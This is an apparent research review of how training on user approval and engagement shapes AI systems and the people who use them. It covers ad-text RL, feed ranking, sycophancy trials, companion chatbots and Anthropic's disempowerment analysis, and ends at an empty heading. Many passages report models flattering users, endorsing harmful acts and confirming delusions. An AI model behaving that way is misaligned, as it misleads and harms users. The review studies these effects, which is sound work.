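In advertising, the viewer gives the feedback but the advertiser is the customer, whereas a chatbot's user is the person the product is meant to serve. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) shows that researchers were training systems to write ads that attract clicks well before today's chat assistants. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the method with nearly 35,000 advertisers.

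Meta's tool suggests other wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use up to five versions, and Facebook then favours whichever performs best. Meta already had records of advertisements that were identical except for their text. In each pair, the researchers treated the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred one, and trained a small Llama 2 model on these preferences much as in RLHF. The preferences therefore came from thousands of people clicking on each advertisement or scrolling past it.

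From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good examples. The click-trained model raised the average click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error implies that the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their text but did not create more advertisements.

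Clicks are a proxy even for the advertiser, who wants sales. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. A click may lead a viewer to a book she loves or waste a minute of her time, and the trial measured no outcome for viewers beyond the click. It therefore cannot show whether the ad text became more misleading, as El and Zou found for some of their simulated sales pitches.

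Some of the extra clicks may also have come from viewers who would otherwise have clicked on other advertisements. If so, the average gain would shrink once every advertiser had the tool.

This trial completed only one round of the feedback loop. The model learned from past advertisements, and advertisers decided which of its suggestions to use. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training, which could produce wording that no person had tried. They suggest that the same approach could work for customer service, online teaching and public health campaigns. Whether people would benefit depends on the measure being optimised. In online teaching, test scores are closer to a student's interests than time on the site, though a system could learn to raise scores without teaching much.

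### What Twitter's feed selected and what its users wanted

A social feed usually ranks posts that other people have written. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that maximises engagement may serve people's impulses at the expense of their considered preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement-based ranking had this effect on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

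In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the top ten posts from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about the emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The engagement-based feed chose angrier posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary). Its posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry or anxious, assuming that a platform would learn to promote whatever made people want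 to come back.

People nevertheless rated the engagement-based feed's posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. The feed therefore increased use while showing people more of the political posts they said they did not want. But the results do not support the claim that users dislike the feed's posts as a whole.

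Asking people what they want would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, mostly because users had screened out posts from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. However, the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement-based feed. A platform with a much larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

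These were reactions to single posts on one day, and they may fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that ranking had no significant effect on people's dislike of political opponents after up to three months. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a more recent trial on X, in which researchers randomly assigned active users to the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the curated one used X more and adopted more conservative political opinions, but their dislike of political opponents did not change.

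Moving people in the opposite direction had no comparable effect, partly because users of the curated feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. In the arithmetic of lasting harm, the survival rate r can therefore be high even if people change their minds easily, because the effect persists through the accounts they follow. This result does not show that the new opinions made anyone worse off. The Twitter audit used posts from followed accounts as its neutral baseline, so it would have missed any influence the algorithm had already had on whom people followed.

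### When AI judges stand in for readers

Developers can avoid the cost of collecting people's reactions by asking a language model to predict them, as the training experiments did with simulated audiences. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with votes from real readers. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They compared each answer only with others to the same question, because a popular question attracts votes to all its answers.

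Four language models tried to rank sets of four answers by their popularity with readers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average score from guessing, Claude scored 0.18 and the other three scored between −0.13 and 0. All four picked the most popular answer less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A statistical predictor trained on the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (0.95) but ranked real ones no better than chance (−0.07). So a company that relied on an AI judge could see its scores rise steadily while learning very little about its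 readers.

Votes are an imperfect standard too. They depend on who wrote an answer, when it appeared and how many people saw it, and the comparison within questions does not remove these influences. Direct comparisons gave a different result, with a panel of 100 annotators preferring the plain AI-written answer to a matched real one about 60% of the time, although they judged the AI answer less human-like in 93% of comparisons. People seem to choose differently when asked to compare two answers than when voting as they browse, and neither choice shows which answer was more accurate or more useful to them.

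The finding is another reason to doubt that simulated users react like real ones, because real people may reward emotional appeals that an AI judge would overlook.

### Feeds of AI-generated video

In a feed of AI-generated video, the same company can both make and rank the videos. A conventional feed can only choose from what people have already made, and it influences creators only as they notice what succeeds and imitate it. If a company trained a video generator on watch time, it would not have to wait for creators to respond. Meta did something similar when it used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements.

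None of these trials tested such a feed, so this argument rests on the mechanism. In Meta's trial, one round of training on clicks raised the click-through rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which is a reason not to assume a dramatic effect straight away. Many rounds could have a quite different effect. A useful trial would compare a generated feed with a feed of human-made videos ranked on the same signal, so that researchers could tell whether generating the videos made any difference beyond ranking them.

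### What company trials leave out

Companies have enough users to measure welfare as well as engagement. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 6,300 survey responses per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. Chai's groups of 10,000 would have reached that number if almost two-thirds of people had responded.

Deciding whom to survey is harder. If one version of a chatbot retains more people than another, a survey of current users compares groups that differ in who stayed as well as in which version they used. The company would need to contact everyone who began the trial, including those who stopped using the chatbot, because some may have stopped for the sake of their health or marriage.

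Long follow-up conflicts with the way companies develop AI. Irvine and colleagues note that even a month-long retention test is expensive, because every user in a group has to stay with the same chatbot throughout. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. To measure the effect of any one update over a year, it would have had to keep some users on an outdated model. It could do this for a small group, then move everyone to the same version and keep surveying both groups. The difference between the groups at the switch would indicate the size of the effect, and the difference some months later how much of it lasted.

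A long trial could still miss effects that spread beyond the treated group. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm changes what people post, because they learn what gets attention, and those posts also reach users of the chronological feed. Assistants could have a similar effect. If people used to a flattering assistant began to expect more praise from their colleagues, including some in the comparison group, both groups would change and the measured difference between them would understate the effect.

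Outsiders can check very little of this work. All the researchers on Meta's advertising paper were current or former Meta employees, and Han and colleagues removed the actual rates of hearts from their chart of earlier trials. OpenAI described its A/B results only in words. Chai was more open and said it was publishing the anonymised conversations and labels behind its reward models. Other researchers can use such data to test whether a reward model favours manipulative replies, but not to find out what happened to the users.

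Independent researchers can recruit their own participants. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), volunteers installed a browser extension that re-ranked their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance, including mental health, political knowledge and engagement. The alternative rankings had statistically significant effects on political polarisation, positive experiences on the platforms and active time spent there, but not on the other seven outcomes, including mental health. People who agree to install such an extension may not be typical, and it can only rearrange or replace what appears on their own screens. Chat assistants are easier to study this way because researchers can write an assistant's instructions themselves and assign people to different versions.

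## Randomised experiments on people who talk with AI

Most randomised experiments on people who talk with AI vary a chatbot's agreeableness or friendliness, traits that training on approval seems to favour, and measure how the people change. The experiments last from a few minutes to about a month.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models agreed with users. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

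The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed the harmful act in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. On the advice questions, they endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, matches the average of these three results, so it is presumably a gap in percentage points. It could hardly be a relative increase, because the forum's readers had endorsed none of the 2,000 posters.

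The Reddit result is hard to interpret. According to a 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models had to answer these posts with one of two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster half the time. A score of about 51% could therefore come from a model that flatters or from one that is bad at predicting the forum's verdicts. Results on posts where readers had backed the poster would help to separate these explanations, since a flattering model would side with the poster in nearly all of them and a guessing model in only half.

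The researchers calculated the 47% figure after leaving out answers that were neutral or endorsed the act only implicitly. A typical model took a clear position on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. That is still a lot of encouragement for acts such as forging signatures. The researchers report that models also affirmed users more than people did under other ways of counting.

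### After one affirming conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had condemned, and read a single reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

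| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had their own memories and opinions to weigh against the chatbot's replies. They were still large for a 20-minute survey. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

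People also preferred the chatbot that affirmed them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward the affirming answers that made people less willing to apologise.

However, the study compared the affirming chatbot with one that condemned people. According to the preprint, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.04 points could therefore come from affirmation making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conversations, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise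 may have done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tried to solve this problem by adding a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, or worse at taking that person's perspective, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more. But the result makes it more likely that criticism produced a substantial part of Cheng's effect.

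Another of the team's experiments did find some differences between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (by 0.26).

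Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether talking with AI inflates people's self-image. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments on political conversations. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion about gun control. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks of personal advice (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26). Perhaps agreement about politics flatters people's intelligence more directly than agreement about personal matters such as sleeping habits, but nobody has tested the two topics side by side.

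### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

The laboratory experiment closest to a full feedback loop tested judgements of faces rather than advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, and it classified 65% of them as sad. A new group of 50 people then did 300 trials with the network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own.

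The new group's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, are the most informative. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. When they worked with the network, they called an average of 56.3% sad, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. The bias grew from 3 percentage points in the first group to 15 in the network, and was 11 in the people who learned from it.

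The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. If people answer at random but say "sad" 53% of the time, a network that finds no pattern in their answers does best by always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, and it called every set sad. When they instead used correct labels, altering just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. The first group's real answers, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these extremes.

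Training an assistant on approval could amplify a slight preference in much the same way. If raters chose a flattering answer over a plain one 53% of the time, the flattering answer's reward under the Bradley–Terry formula would be only about 0.12β higher. But an assistant that always chose the higher-scoring answer would flatter every time. This is an inference, since the network in the experiment learned to imitate judgements and received no reward for pleasing anyone.

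People did not amplify the bias when they took the network's place. A second group, who had studied the first group's answers, called 54.8% of sets sad, about the same as the first group. A third group called 50.6% of sets sad alone and hardly more, 51.5%, when they saw the second group's answers. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% when the other answer came from the network.

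Participants deferred partly because the answers were labelled as coming from an AI. When they believed that the network's answers came from a person, they changed their own answer in only 17% of disagreements and ended up answering "sad" 55.3% of the time. When they believed that human answers came from an AI, they changed their answer in 32% of disagreements and ended up answering "sad" 54.6% of the time.

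In Cheng's second experiment, by contrast, people rated the adviser higher when it was labelled human, but the label made no significant difference to their judgements. This may be because people expect a computer to be better than a person at averaging faces but not at settling a family quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits this explanation.

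Glickman and Sharot's second task shows that the same process can improve people's judgement. In it, 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. Over 30 trials each, an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that overstated the share by 25 points raised their own bias from 0.6 to 2.7. Both effects grew in longer follow-ups with 50 people each.

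Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the other one, although both had influenced them equally. People may therefore overlook the influence they would object to, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on asking them whether an AI system has changed them.

In a third experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Before the 100 participants saw any of these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time. Participants who then looked at the generated pictures picked white men significantly more often, while those who looked at abstract patterns did not.

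None of these experiments used the last group's answers to train another network, so none completed a second turn of the loop. The first group also seemed to correct itself without any help, calling 56.7% of sets sad in the first block of trials but only 51.9% in later ones. People who spend time away from a biased system might lose some of what they learned from it.

### Weeks of conversation

Three larger trials followed people for three or four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports another. The third is the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

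| Trial | Participants | Contact with the chatbot | What researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; free, personal or non-personal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five degrees of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory or none |
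| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. People often cite this as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, but the trial doesn't show that, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

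The effects of the assigned conditions were small and mixed. After controlling for time spent, people who used voice ended slightly less lonely than those who typed (by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

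Even these are not clean randomised comparisons, because the assigned version also affected how long people talked. They spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Holding time constant removes from the estimate any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking. It also means comparing different kinds of people, since someone who types for six minutes a day may be keener than someone who talks for six.

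Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season. A group that spent the same time each day on something else would have helped rule these out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, some people talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games.

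**Relationship-seeking AI.** Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by joking, claiming feelings or taking an interest in the user's life. They set the strength of this behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, rather than by writing different instructions.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. An assistant trained on first impressions would therefore learn to be more relationship-seeking than people's later ratings justify.

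Participants' attachment to the chatbot held up better than their enjoyment of it. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6.0 points), and at the end they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8). The second result is a measured shift in preferences that would lead people to return to AI companionship. The increase in sadness is less clear evidence because it came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

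The trait had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect of the trait within a month. They provide little evidence about the effect of using a chatbot at all, because both groups used one.

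The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who talked about emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had only one conversation, suggests that emotional health improved in the political group and stayed the same in the emotional group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

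Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose, and people liked the most effusive version less. User feedback might therefore lead to companions near the dose that creates the most attachment, rather than to the most extreme ones. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default behaviour to that dose.

**Sycophantic advice.** In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had talked to the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for personal advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. But they did not spend less time with other people.

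The difference in satisfaction could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives than before, or that the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied, perhaps by giving better advice about friends. The group without AI does not help distinguish these explanations because it answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys.

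### Where the longer trials disagree

In Ibrahim's trial, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot over three weeks. In Kirk's, feelings of connection and understanding declined with every version, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. The measures differ, since Kirk's also covered whether the AI seemed aware of the user's thoughts. The chatbots also behaved differently. A chatbot that agrees with someone's account of a quarrel gives that person a new reason to feel understood each time, whereas a chatbot's claims to have feelings may lose their effect with repetition.

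The trials' findings on personal topics also seem to conflict, but their comparisons and outcome measures differed. In Kirk's trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with political ones. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations reduced emotional dependence compared with conversations on topics people chose themselves. People who chose their own topics could raise whatever troubled them most, while the personal prompts included exercises such as reflecting on what one is grateful for. Wanting to discuss problems with a chatbot is also not quite the same as feeling distressed without it.

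The trials' results are more consistent for mood and mental health, since affective well-being did not differ between Ibrahim's three chatbots either. So the traits studied changed what people wanted and expected more clearly than how they felt in general.

### Paid participants, self-report and older models

All these findings rely heavily on self-reports. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise but did not check whether participants later apologised. A person whom a chatbot has just called reasonable may briefly report being less willing to apologise, yet still apologise that evening.

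In the one behavioural test Kirk and colleagues included, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot when the study ended, and 44% did. The odds were about half as high among people who had spoken to it only once. But users of relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of relationship-avoiding ones, so this test supports the attachment finding less strongly than the questionnaires do.

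Paying participants changes who keeps using a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. In ordinary life, people who find flattery irritating can leave, while people who love it can talk for hours. A trial that pays everyone for about the same amount of contact will overstate the effect on people who dislike flattery and probably understate it on those who love it. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum and far less than the use that worries clinicians and parents.

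The researchers also chose situations in which agreement was likely to matter. For their live conversations, Cheng and colleagues required participants to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, which excluded 881 of 1,713 recruits. The prompts in Ibrahim's trial concerned questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Agreement would presumably have less effect on less important topics, such as a recipe.

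Companies have since replaced the models in these studies. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. This is a serious problem for Cheng's survey of 11 models, since newer models may endorse bad conduct more or less often. It matters less for the experiments on people, because the researchers set the models' behaviour themselves. A newer model that flattered people in the same way would probably have a similar effect, or a stronger one if it flattered more skilfully.

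### From weeks to years

A null result after a month does not rule out a large effect over several years. Suppose a friendlier chatbot lowered emotional health by 0.02 standard deviations a month, an effect too small for Kirk's trial to distinguish from zero. If half of the accumulated harm carried over from each month to the next, the total would level off at 0.04 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice. If all of it carried over, the total after five years would be 1.2 standard deviations, enough to leave a person who started at the average with worse emotional health than almost 90% of the population. The trial could also have missed a benefit of the same size.

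Some harms may also take time to begin. Ibrahim's participants were less satisfied with their social lives but saw people as often as before. If dissatisfaction leads someone to call her friends less, and they then call her less, the loss of contact would appear long after a three-week trial had ended. The drop in satisfaction may have been an early sign of such a loss, or it may have come from comparing friends with the chatbot and faded once people stopped using it.

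Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations people have would not give the long-run effect. Cheng's participants moved 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, so six such steps would take someone from one end to the other, but people's opinions of themselves don't change that way. An effect can fade before the next conversation or reach a ceiling. The friend on the other side of the quarrel may also dispute the chatbot's account of events, which could weaken the effect. In Ibrahim's trial, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a move to a new level than a steady weekly increase.

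Repeated conversations can produce effects that a single conversation does not. Among Kirk's participants who talked to a chatbot once, those with a relationship-seeking version were not significantly more inclined to seek AI companionship a month later (a difference of 1.3 points, p = 0.51). After a month of weekday conversations, the difference was 5.8 points. Belief that AI systems are really conscious followed the same pattern, with no significant change after one conversation and a rise of 4.9 points after a month.

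## Observation of everyday AI use

A trial that pays people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day will include few who talk to one for hours, and probably few whose delusions grow with each reply. Researchers can look for such people in companies' records and in surveys of users. But these people chose how to use AI, and whatever led to that choice may also explain how they fared.

### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

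Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked for Anthropic, which develops Claude. That gave them access outsiders lack and a stake in the results, although the findings are not favorable to the company.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above the wildlife she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not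 by itself count as disempowerment. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still see her situation accurately and act on her values.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, where the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.
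- Value judgement distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

Potential for harm does not show that harm occurred. By the same definition, a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls the treatment and explains the illness, yet most patients are better off for seeing a doctor.

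To protect privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio, which let them study the conversations without reading them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant material, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated and summarised the remaining conversations, and software grouped similar summaries into general descriptions. With this method, the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next or ask what she did afterwards.

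It also relies heavily on Claude to judge Claude. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because a classifier that rated everything mild would fail it only on the severe cases.

### How common it was

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis.

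The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly uses an assistant to discuss her marriage.

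Small rates can still produce large counts. As a hypothetical, if people had 100 million conversations a day with chat assistants and one in a thousand had severe potential, that would be 100,000 a day.

The number of severe conversations does not show how many people are affected. If a hypothetical risk of one severe case per 1,000 conversations fell evenly on everyone, a person who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 63% chance of at least one severe case that year. If the risk fell entirely on 1% of users, a tenth of their conversations would be severe and nobody else would have any. Lasting harm seems more likely in the second scenario, because the same people would go through the experience repeatedly, but researchers cannot tell the two scenarios apart from single transcripts.

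Some conversations contained signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

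Errors could also push the figures up. A rate of 0.048% is about 1 in 2,000, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 4,000 ordinary conversations would account for about half of it. The researchers found one such mistake, in which a search for users who treated the assistant as their master also picked up users who made the assistant call *them* master.

Press accounts have described delusions that grow over a long chat. The descriptions of reality distortion add that the assistant seldom invented the false belief. More often the user voiced a suspicion, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the user treated the agreement as proof and went on to a larger claim. Most of these conversations escalated. Users who handed over moral judgements or decisions usually showed a steadier pattern, returning for one verdict or script after another.

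### Higher approval and a rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, whereas a change in the model's behaviour should have appeared at once. Users also discussed personal subjects more often as the year went on, but that cannot fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within the high-risk subjects. People may have become more comfortable confiding in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

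A change in which conversations users rate could by itself raise the share with disempowerment potential. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about failed tasks and 20 cases of disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 700 and the share of those 20 cases rises from 2% to 2.9%. The cause of a rise therefore can't be identified from its timing alone, and the same is true of the loss of diversity in ChatGPT conversations after new versions arrived.

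The finding most relevant to feedback loops is that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where there were signs that users had acted, or judged something, against their own values, and those signs often included regret. This is what one would expect if people approve of answers before the consequences are clear and never find out that some were false.

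One weakness of the comparison is that no user rated a more careful answer to the same question. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend is a narcissist may be pleased to get any clear reply, and might have liked a better one just as much. However, the pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise merely because coding tasks fail more often and attract complaints.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass on users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 synthetic prompts that invited such answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking more selectively did not much raise or lower the share of disempowering answers. Training directly on users' thumbs-up ratings instead might increase it.

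### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, paired a month-long randomised trial with an analysis of company records. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user expressing loneliness or the assistant using a pet name. Here too, nobody read the conversations, and the primary authors worked for the developer.

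The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT. It compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, so an average over all users would hide the small group that produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Very heavy use was associated with self-reported signs of dependence.

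In a November 2024 survey, 4,076 people from the two groups described how they saw ChatGPT. Power users were slightly more likely to consider it a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority in either group held these views. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had first launched on phones. The survey may therefore have missed some of the most attached users.

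Records of everyday use can mislead about the effects of AI, such as whether voice makes people emotionally dependent. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But in the accompanying trial, people assigned to voice ended up no more dependent than those who typed for the same length of time. Emotional cues are not the same as dependence, but the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

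### A year with AI companions

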